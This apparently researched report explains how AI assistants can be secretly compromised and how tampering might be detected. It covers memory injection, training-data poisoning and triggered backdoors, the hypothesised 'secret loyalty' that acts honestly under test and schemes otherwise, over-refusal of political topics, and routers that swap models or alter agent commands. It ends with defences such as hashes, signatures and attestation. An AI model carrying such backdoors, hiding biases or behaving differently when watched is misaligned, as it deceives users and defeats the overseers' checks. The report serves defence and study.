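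ChatGPT users can also ask the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary chat set to run without stored memories or custom instructions. The temporary chat provides a rough baseline. A blatant preference for one vendor might show up in a few attempts, but a subtler one would take many repetitions to detect. The user's genuine saved preferences also make the two sets of answers differ.

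The makers of assistants can do more against these attacks than users can. Microsoft says that it filters known attack patterns in Copilot and separates users' instructions from outside content, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Pulipaka and colleagues tested warnings in the system prompt against storing memories from documents. A simple warning made little difference to GPT-5.4, which still stored 97% of the planted memories meant to change its advice or manner. A warning refined by an automated search reduced this to zero. On Kimi K2.6, the refined warning reduced the rate to 6%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 65%.

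TechRadar describes a different approach from Forcepoint, a security company, in which the assistant would store each memory with a record of its source and whether the user had confirmed it, and would hold contradictory entries until the user approved them. A label showing that a supposed preference came from a web page would make the planted entry in the bookkeeping example much easier to spot. It would help less against the promotional buttons, because the assistant would record their text as coming from the user.

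## Behaviour trained into the model's weights

A behaviour learned in training is stored in the same billions of numbers as the model's grammar and factual knowledge, and is copied along with them. It has no separate location where somebody could read and delete it, as they could the text of a planted memory or a hidden line in a chat template.

### How planted examples change the weights

During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict each next fragment, and calculates how wrong the predictions were. Engineers call this error the loss. The software then shifts every weight a tiny amount in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next text. Write θ for the weights and L(θ, x) for the loss on an example x. After many repetitions, the weights come close to:

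- θ* = the θ that minimises [the sum of L(θ, x) over clean examples] + [the sum of L(θ, x) over planted examples]

The procedure treats both sums alike, because the software has no information about who wrote an example or why.

A vendor might plant conversations online in which someone asks for accounting software and an assistant recommends the vendor's package. Training on each conversation shifts the model's weights slightly towards that recommendation, while honest reviews of other packages shift them back, so the trained model ends up somewhere in between. An attacker can avoid most of this opposing effect by adding a trigger to the planted conversations, which is a feature that hardly ever occurs elsewhere in the training data. The model can then fit both the planted and the clean examples by learning to recommend the package only when the trigger is present. Because the clean examples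 almost never contain the trigger, they do little to correct this behaviour, and the model's ordinary answers stay much the same.

Developers train assistants in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant from a smaller collection of conversations and ratings. Outsiders can tamper with pre-training data more easily. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to appear in the site's regular public copies. Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the pre-training data for OLMo, an open model, so they calculate that an attacker could alter about 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

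Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. The one exception they mention is when a developer trains on users' ratings, because outsiders could then coax biased answers from the assistant and rate them highly.

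Someone with the finished weights can also edit them directly. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an edited version of the open model GPT-J that gave misinformation on chosen subjects. Its makers put it on Hugging Face to show how people might unknowingly download such a model.

Whatever the method, the behaviour is stored in the weights. Every server that loads them and every company that builds a specialised model from them starts with it, and a restart or a new conversation does not remove it. An operator who finds an altered template can install the original, but replacing poisoned weights requires a clean version of the model, which may not exist if the planted examples were in the data from the start.

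### What 250 documents can do

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the pre-training data, at least for one simple backdoor. Earlier studies had assumed the attacker does, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it.

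For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. They counted a rise of 50 as visibly damaged text, and the rise exceeded 200 in the successfully poisoned models.

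The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest this may offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Gibberish is also easy to learn, because the model does not have to get anything right. To steer a buyer towards one accounting package, a model has to write a sensible comparison that favours that package. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents would be enough for subtle manipulation, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

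They also tried two other payloads. In one experiment, the trigger made Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) so that it obeyed harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. These payloads are closer to realistic misuse, but both are all-or-nothing changes, whereas a slanted recommendation is a matter of degree.

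Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depended heavily on its payload. They planted four behaviours in separate models of 604 million to 7 billion weights, with the planted text making up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens each time. That is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A gibberish backdoor worked almost perfectly, and it still worked at 0.001%. A backdoor meant to make the models obey harmful requests failed even at 0.1%. Its trigger often made the answers incoherent, but not measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, with only 5% of OLMo's full pre-training, were too weak to learn such a complicated response.

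Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, and that this text let users bypass the model's safeguards. One demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack would work, but this one involved a real product whose developer had not agreed to any experiment.

### Triggers that users supply themselves

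As with altered templates, an attacker who wants to affect ordinary users needs a trigger that those users will supply unknowingly. When the behaviour is trained into the weights, the trigger can be a whole topic.

This idea goes back to virtual prompt injection, which Yan and colleagues described in 2024. A model trained on planted examples answers questions on a chosen topic as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction. According to *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small amount of planted data in that earlier work changed the answers on specific topics and left other answers unaffected. The user's experience is the same as with an altered template, but an operator who logs every prompt will find nothing unusual.

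Li and colleagues compared virtual prompt injection with their own method, in which an AI agent writes the planted examples. One test was close to the accounting case: when a user mentioned a general category of product or service, the model was supposed to recommend one particular brand. These are the success rates after fine-tuning with different numbers of planted examples:

| Model | Method | 10 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
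|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Virtual prompt injection | 55% | 69% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | AutoBackdoor | 61% | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Virtual prompt injection | 50% | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | AutoBackdoor | 46% | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Virtual prompt injection | 37% | 61% | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | AutoBackdoor | 31% | 63% | 82% | 95% |

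The newer method was not clearly more effective, but its planted examples looked more natural. They scored 5.0 for stealthiness, against about 3.2 for virtual prompt injection, so someone cleaning the data would be less likely to notice them.

The abstract describes 200 planted examples as a small number, but they made up 20% of the fine-tuning data. A small firm that trains on a dataset from the internet could conceivably end up with that proportion, but a large developer would probably notice if a fifth of its data came from an attacker. Souly and colleagues found evidence that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, but they did not test recommendations. A clean model will also name a famous brand some of the time, so the success rates probably overstate the attack's effect.

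The length of a conversation can also be a trigger. A model receives information about each token's position so that it can track word order, and its calculations therefore reflect how long the text is. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length. In a test that sorted news articles into four categories, 90 planted examples gave the attack an average success rate of 91%, compared with about 25% for a clean model.

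Longer texts might also differ in wording, so Wen and colleagues checked whether the model was responding to length or to wording. They changed only the position numbers in short articles, so that the words appeared to be further apart. At normal spacing, the model gave the attacker's category 24% of the time, about as often as that category occurs anyway. At double spacing this rose to 82%, and at triple spacing to 100%.

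In another experiment, a simulated user chatted normally with a model trained to email the conversation to an attacker. The model produced a correct email command in 1% of trials with conversations under 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% above 700. The longest group had only 32 trials, and Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. A real leak would also need an assistant that can send email without asking for confirmation. But 700 tokens is around 500 English words, so many conversations would pass that length within a few exchanges. A backdoor triggered by conversation length would therefore reach nearly as many users as a manipulation that is always active. Testers could miss it if they asked only short questions, because the model would behave normally.

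Ordinary training data contains long texts with honest answers, which can weaken a backdoor triggered by length. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples of the triggering length, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by one exact length fell to 78%. A backdoor triggered by any length above a threshold still succeeded 95% of the time.

### Preferences that are always on

Zhang and colleagues also planted a behaviour that needed no trigger, which they call belief manipulation. They chose 50 comparisons between competing products, such as two brands of printer, and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. The planted conversations always favoured one particular product or the false answer. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each comparison, using 40 for training and 10 for testing, so that a model could not succeed by repeating what it had seen.

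For each test question they prepared two answers and calculated how probable the model found each one. The attack succeeded on a question if:

- P(answer the attacker wants | question) > P(opposite answer | question)

The effect is the difference between the poisoned and the clean model in how often this happens. At every model size the poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's choice, and they still did so after post-training. Zhang and colleagues give the size of the shift only in charts, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so it was no larger than that. In one example, a model with 7 billion weights answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and supplied wrong areas for both. (Texas is much larger.)

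This measure is cleaner than counting recommendations, but it is further from what users experience. A model can assign a higher probability to one prepared sentence than to another and still write a more balanced answer of its own.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between the poisoned and clean models on eight standard benchmarks. These benchmarks test things like school science and common sense, so a preference between printer brands would hardly affect the score. The clean models also averaged only about 50%, so the tests are not very sensitive for models this small.

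It is unclear how much planted text such a preference requires, because Zhang and colleagues tested amounts below 0.1% of the data only for gibberish. All 100 comparisons shared that 0.1%, so each got about a million tokens if the researchers divided the text evenly. That is two or three times the 420,000 tokens that sufficed for gibberish, which suggests that planting a single commercial preference might not take enormously more text, though the effect was also far weaker.

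They expect such text to pass most filters because it is ordinary English, without the markup errors or toxic language that filters look for. Attacks that use product preferences also come close to what Fendley and colleagues call "clean label" attacks, in which a human checker would judge every altered example correct. A checker might accept a claim that one printer is more reliable than another as a reasonable opinion.

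Medical claims are easier to check, and errors in them can be more dangerous. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They planted misinformation about some medical concepts and kept others as controls. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2025), a US government website on patient safety, even a small amount of misinformation produced models that could endanger patients.

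Alber and colleagues also counted how often The Pile mentions each concept. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. Most of the mentions came from collections of biomedical papers and abstracts. An attacker writing about blood pressure would therefore compete with a great deal of professional text, while one writing about an obscure medicine might face very little. If so, few users would be able to recognise a wrong answer on the subjects that are easiest to poison.

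HealthManagement.org's *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* concludes from the study that developers need more than conventional benchmarks to check medical models. A model can do well on a general medical examination and still be wrong about the medicine a patient asks about.

### What survives later training

Developers train a model further after pre-training, and companies that adopt it may train it again for their own purposes. This further training changes the weights in response to errors. A dormant backdoor causes no errors on examples without the trigger, so the training puts little direct pressure on it. It may still fade as the weights change for other reasons. Researchers have tested several combinations:

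| Study | Planted behaviour | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Post-training as an assistant | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Product preferences and false facts, no trigger | The same | A consistent bias at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German after a trigger | At least 1,700 more steps of clean pre-training | A slowly declining success rate |
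| Wen and colleagues | Revealing the system prompt in long inputs | Fine-tuning to sort news articles | About 40% success |
| Li and colleagues | Biased recommendations and other topic-based payloads | Fine-tuning and other standard defences | Often more than 60% success |

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the full path from a poisoned web page to a finished assistant. They planted the text in pre-training, then trained the models on good example answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after this post-training. The failure of the fourth, a backdoor for harmful requests, can't be attributed to post-training because the models had not learned it reliably beforehand.

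An earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), found that safety training often fails to remove a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor after pre-training, using large amounts of malicious data, which an outside attacker could hardly do. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment answers this objection for the simpler payloads.

In Souly and colleagues' language experiment, three ways of mixing the planted examples into the data all produced almost perfect backdoors, which then faded at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A success rate measured just after poisoning therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete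 attack.

The result from Wen and colleagues matters most to a company that adopts somebody else's model, because checking only how well the model did its new task would not have exposed the backdoor. The backdoored model initially revealed its system prompt every time the input was a few tokens past the threshold. After additional training on news articles, it still did so about 40% of the time, yet it sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had started without the backdoor.

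Always-on manipulation should be easier to train away in one respect, because it is never dormant and every honest example on the same subject can correct it. Zhang and colleagues used general conversations in post-training, which probably included few comparisons of the chosen products. The bias survived, so general training can leave it in place, but a developer who knew about it might still be able to remove it.

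None of these experiments tested the effect of planted pre-training text on a large commercial assistant. The models trained from scratch had at most 13 billion weights, and commercial developers do much more post-training than Zhang and colleagues could. There is good evidence that later training fails to remove planted behaviour from small models, but extending that conclusion to the largest models is mostly extrapolation.

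### Systematic bias and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne classify planted behaviour by sophistication. Systematic ideological bias is a consistent political slant, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, that comes from poisoned training data. Basic backdoors are triggered behaviours like those described above. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty schemes on its own initiative to advance an attacker's interests, in many different situations and without a trigger.

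An assistant with a simple commercial bias recommends the same accounting package to everyone who asks for one. An assistant secretly loyal to the vendor would work out what helps the vendor in each situation. It might recommend a competitor to anyone who appears to be testing it, raise doubts about that competitor with a buyer who is about to sign, and answer honestly the rest of the time. An investigator would have no fixed trigger to search for or steady pattern to measure. The extent of the assistant's influence would depend on its own judgement of when acting was worthwhile.

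According to Banerjee and Aarne, a secret loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in the capability of the model, and the attacker's method could be identical. Planted data that gives one model a crude bias might give a more capable model a goal to pursue. They doubt that poisoning web pages would be precise enough to instil a loyalty, and consider insiders with access to post-training a more plausible route. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

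None of the experiments described above produced a secret loyalty, so the concept remains a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it, but thought this might change in the near future. Such judgements become outdated quickly, so theirs may not hold for the newest models.

They also cite two recent results that make planted behaviour harder to trace. In one, Phantom Transfer, a language model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In the other, on "inductive backdoors", a model learned both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither.

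### Planted or accidental

If a model can learn a behaviour from examples that do not contain it, it can also learn one that nobody intended. Finding a bias in a test therefore does not establish where the bias came from, as a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 illustrates.

The security company CrowdStrike asked a DeepSeek model to write programs and added details irrelevant to the programming. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that severe security flaws became up to 50% more likely when the request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

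The 50% is a relative increase. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* gives a normal rate of flawed programs of about 19%, which rose to 27.2% when the requested program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is about eight more flawed programs in every 100. A developer who received one of them could not tell whether the mention of Tibet had contributed to the flaw.

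This looks very much like a backdoor triggered by a topic. Somebody may have planted it, but it could also be accidental. DeepSeek may have trained the model to avoid certain political subjects, with worse code as a side effect. Or the model may have learned from its training data to associate those subjects with poor code.

Another CrowdStrike result is stronger evidence of political training. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, although it had planned valid answers in its written reasoning. VentureBeat takes the figures as a sign of how far DeepSeek "is designed to suppress" sensitive subjects. That reasonably explains the refusals, since a model would be unlikely to learn them from examples of code. It explains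 the security flaws less well, because a developer can want a model to avoid a subject without wanting it to write unsafe programs.

The general problem follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis:

- odds that somebody planted the bias, after observing it = odds beforehand × P(such a bias | planted) / P(such a bias | accidental)

If ordinary training is as likely as an attacker to produce a bias, observing that bias does not make an attack more likely. A preference for a famous accounting package is an example, since the web mentions famous products more often. A preference for an obscure package that appears only when users say they run a charity is much harder to explain as an accident. An attacker who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to choose a bias that the model might have acquired anyway.

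Investigators also often lack an untampered version of the model to compare against. They can compare an altered template with the developer's original, but DeepSeek-R1 is itself the original, so an untampered version may not exist. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, notes that CrowdStrike compared the model's code with that of other leading models. Such a comparison can show that DeepSeek-R1 is unusual, but the models' data and training differ in many ways, any of which might explain the result.

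The distinction makes no difference to the person who runs the insecure program, but it determines whether the flaw counts as a compromise, which requires an unauthorised or undisclosed change. Settling this means tracing the behaviour to particular training examples and whoever supplied them. Banerjee and Aarne consider such tracing difficult even for developers, because the largest models train on trillions of tokens. Outsiders who have only the weights cannot do it. The developer owns the records that might settle the matter, and in the DeepSeek case is also the party under suspicion.

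## Tampering where the model is run, and proving what was run

Even if the developer's published model file is clean, whoever controls the server, or a service between the server and the user, can change the prompt, the model or the reply. An inspector who checks only the published file will not detect these changes.

### Resellers and routers

Many applications reach a model through an intermediary, called a router, relay or gateway. Companies use these services to access several developers' models through one account. Other customers use them to get a lower price, or because the developer does not sell in their country. A business owner who asks an app about accounting packages may be using such a service without knowing it.

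Encryption does not stop the router from reading or changing messages. The app encrypts its connection to the router, and the router encrypts its own connection to the developer, but the router has to decrypt the message in between. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router therefore holds the whole conversation as readable text. It could add a line favouring one accounting package to the question before passing it on, or change the package named in the answer. Some requests pass through several routers, and customers usually see only the first, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

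The simplest abuse is model substitution, in which the seller charges for one model but runs a cheaper one. This counts as a compromise because the customer doesn't know about it, although the obvious motive is to save money rather than to influence users.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested three of them in detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical examination questions correctly through Google's own service. The model that the resellers sold under that name scored about 37%.

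The researchers then tried to identify the models by fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers with those that known models give to the same chosen questions. In 11 of 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, for example, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled a small open-weight model called GLM-4-9B.

Four of the 11 cases don't look like fraud, because they matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a cheating seller has little reason to do that. Some of the 11 could be errors, but in a controlled trial covering only three of the eight models, the method wrongly flagged honest services just 3% of the time, too rarely to explain 11 mismatches. The fingerprints of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, although its medical score had collapsed. Either the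 fingerprints were wrong, or something other than a swapped model caused the collapse, perhaps different settings or added instructions.

A later audit of newer models, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both with the official services. The researchers chose questions that the official models answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten low-priced relays gave results significantly different from the official service's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if price made no difference.

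In the worst case, a relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official one answered all of them correctly. The questions were chosen to separate strong models from weak ones, so the gap on ordinary questions would probably be smaller. The audit can also miss a relay that substitutes another model for only some requests. When the researchers simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to the related model GPT-6 Luna, their test flagged it in only 4% of the simulations. A relay that passes once may also fail later. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, 7 had gained or lost a flag.

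For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service, which is a possible sign of hidden instructions. Even 4,200 tokens corresponds to around 3,000 words. The relays may have added text to the prompt, which some services do openly, or inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could not tell which, but at one relay they confirmed from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

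### Routers that alter commands

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct tampering. They tested 28 paid routers, bought from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the commands that a model sends to an agent's tools. The altered commands were still valid, so the agent's software would run them.

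Two routers used triggers, according to Help Net Security. One began altering commands only after 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions in which the agent acted without asking its user for approval. These are backdoors, but the trigger is in the router's software, so examining the model cannot reveal it.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 replies. If the replies were independent, the rate for such requests is probably below about 0.1%. But they sent isolated requests for code and setup advice, which would not have triggered a router set to tamper only with unattended agents. They also included only services with an English website and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded much of the market that Liu and colleagues examined. Neither sample was random, so neither study gives a rate for routers in general.

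Attackers can also take over a router run by an honest operator. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into the widely used router software LiteLLM, which gave them access to every request and reply on the affected systems. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and strangers soon routed about 2 billion tokens through them. That traffic included 440 sessions of a coding agent, 401 of which ran without asking for approval. Their users probably did not know whose servers were handling their code.

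### Weights changed in a running machine's memory

Before a model can answer, software copies its weights from disk into the memory of the server's processors. Someone who changes the copy in memory changes the model's answers without changing the file on disk.

Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for servers and their built-in software, demonstrated such a change on an NVIDIA platform. Lyngaas (2026) reported this for CNN on 29 October in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which Scripps News also carried. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

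To do this, an attacker usually has to get onto a network that connects to one of two components: a data processing unit (a chip that helps run data centres) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer through which administrators manage a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. An attacker with access to the data processing unit can read and change the machine's memory, and the whole attack takes less than a minute.

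An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) presents the demonstration as joint work with NVIDIA, which is compatible with the spokesperson's account. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher who reviewed the findings for CNN, considered them credible and said that the attacks are fundamentally the same as other attacks on direct memory access. Security engineers have long known that a device with access to memory can alter a program, but using that access to alter a model's judgement was new.

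CNN reported individual examples without success rates, so the effect size and the effect on unrelated answers are unknown. The access that the attack needs is realistic. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA reports that its security team found 18 vulnerabilities in the software of such controllers and built nine working exploits. Cyber Security News (2026) notes that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in one kind of controller to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

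The fact that an attack needs security settings to be off is less reassuring if they are off by default. This is true of a different attack, Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that a new version needs a memory protection to be disabled, which is the default. Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that earlier versions could reduce a model's accuracy, but that nobody has reported Rowhammer in real use. These results concern workstation graphics cards, so they don't show how data centres configure their servers.

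Malicious software on the server can also change weights in memory without hardware access. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory test in which a malicious program module rewrote a model's weights inside the graphics processor to corrupt its answers. They work for Stealthium, which sells a tool for detecting such tampering.

A restart should remove the alteration, because the server reloads the weights from disk. But NVIDIA warns that a compromised management controller can give an attacker persistent, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines. The attacker could then repeat the alteration after each restart.

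### Comparing a file with the original

The most direct way to show that nobody has altered a file is to compare it with the publisher's original. This works well for chat templates because they are readable text. A program can mark every changed line in seconds, and a person then has to read only those lines to tell tampering from harmless adaptation.

Comparing a download with the developer's original works less well for weights. Volunteers make smaller GGUF files by compressing the original weights, which rounds the numbers throughout, so the two files don't match. A user could repeat the compression and compare the results, but would need the same software and settings as the volunteer. Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of compressed models on Hugging Face, so most people who run compressed models at home face this difficulty. They also found no independent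 checks of template integrity in 2026. Downloaders tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety, although earlier downloaders may not have checked the file either.

A hash makes comparison possible without a second copy of the file. It is a short string that a program calculates from the whole file, and changing a single character gives a different result. Write H for the calculation. The check succeeds if:

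- H(file received) = H(file published)

Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the two files are identical. The check takes little more time than reading the file once, and hashes are routine throughout computing. But the expected hash has to come from a source the attacker does not control. Otherwise, a distributor who alters a template can post the altered file's hash beside it, and everyone who checks will find a match.

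A hash also verifies a file only at the time it is checked. In the NemoClaw demonstration of August 2026, a malicious web page changed the template on a model server that was already running, so a check at download would not have detected the change. According to Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), an update fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, but Windows users still had to restrict access to the server themselves.

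### Digital signatures

A digital signature adds evidence of who published a file. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker who alters the file cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. The calculation takes very little computation, and the hard part is guarding the secret key and making sure that users have the right public one.

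A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the publisher signed it, but not that the file was clean when signed. A developer who had unknowingly trained on planted web pages, like the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, would sign the poisoned model, and every later signature check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if an insider altered the model before it was signed.

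A developer's signature is not valid for a volunteer's GGUF version of the model, because compression changes the file. The volunteer can sign the new file, but this shows only who made it. Users still have to trust that the volunteer changed nothing else.

Developers could also sign each answer, which would help against dishonest routers. If the signature covered the request, the model's name and the reply, a router could not change any of them unnoticed. A signature on the reply alone would not reveal an instruction that the router had added to the question. The technique is well understood, but in April 2026 Liu and colleagues wrote that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the customer and the model.

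### Records of origin

A provenance record lists who made a file, from which materials and with which tools. Publishers of ordinary software can follow a standard called SLSA, which cryptographically protects these records from when a program is built until it is installed. Fogel and colleagues found nothing equivalent for chat templates in open-weight models.

The G7 countries have published guidance on a related document, an AI "bill of materials" that lists a system's components. Cyber Security News reports that the guidance covers seven groups of information, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties. A company that buys an AI system could ask for such a list and have an auditor compare it with what the supplier delivered. The main cost is labour, especially for a training set of trillions of tokens from many sources.

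The person who might have something to hide usually writes the record, so its value depends on whether anyone else can check it. Even an accurate record may list only the collection of web pages the developer used, without showing that somebody planted 250 of them. Records are more useful once someone suspects tampering, because investigators can use them to identify which datasets to search.

A record also needs someone accountable for it. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four had closed by publication. None documented where it sent customers' requests.

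### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is meant to let a remote user check what a server is running now, which file checks cannot do. It relies on an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or change.

When the enclave loads a program, the hardware calculates the program's hash, m. The user's software sends a fresh random number, n, and the enclave has a key, k, for its encrypted connection. The hardware then signs all three:

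- attestation = signature by the hardware on (m, n, k), where m = H(program loaded)

The user's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that m is the expected value. It also checks n, to confirm that the answer is not an old one, and k, to confirm that the answer comes from the machine at the other end of this connection. The software sends the user's question only after these checks pass. The app would have to do the checking, so the business owner would never see it.

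Xie and colleagues built a router on this principle. The part that handles readable text runs in an enclave and passes every message on unchanged, while the operator manages accounts and billing outside the enclave. In their tests, the router blocked all four types of router attack that Liu and colleagues described and added about six milliseconds per request. The router offers no proof of what happens after a message reaches the provider, which Xie and colleagues assume to be honest.

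Running the model itself in secure hardware covers that last stage. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown this causes, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA processor. Output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, when the processor handled 64 requests at a time, and by about 15% when it handled one. The slowdown for busy services would be closer to 3%, although a large model spread over many processors might behave differently.

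Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues instead point to whether providers are willing to install suitable hardware and software and publish the hashes that users should expect. Routers with attestation were already available in 2026, but Xie and colleagues note that users could verify the enclave only after sending their request.

Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't prove that the program is harmless. A model with a poisoned preference for one vendor would pass every time, because its weights are the ones the developer published. Somebody also has to read the program and confirm that it matches the expected hash. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their router to 851 lines for this reason. In a small trial, they planted ten faults in it and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten, so users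 might eventually delegate the reading to such agents.

The guarantee also depends on the hardware. The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* describes a flaw in AMD's server processors, found at ETH Zurich, that could have let a malicious cloud provider forge attestations. AMD has since issued patches. Protection against attacks like Eclypsium's comes from the enclave's isolation, which must include the memory that holds the weights. If an attacker broke the isolation after loading, the hash m would stay the same, because it describes the program as loaded.

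The following table sets each place of compromise against the proof most likely to expose it.

| Place of compromise | Proof that could expose it | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Template in a downloaded file | Comparison with the developer's template, or a trusted hash or signature | A change made after the check |
| Template on a running server | Repeated comparison with the approved template | A change made and reversed between checks |
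| Operator's system prompt | Comparison with an approved copy stored elsewhere | A bias that the operator itself approved |
| Assistant's memory | A record of where each stored note came from | A planted note that seems to come from the user |
| Weights altered after publication | Hash or signature from the developer | An altered GGUF version, which the developer's signature does not cover |
| Weights poisoned during training | None directly; records of origin can help trace the source | Planted examples in a dataset that the record lists as legitimate |
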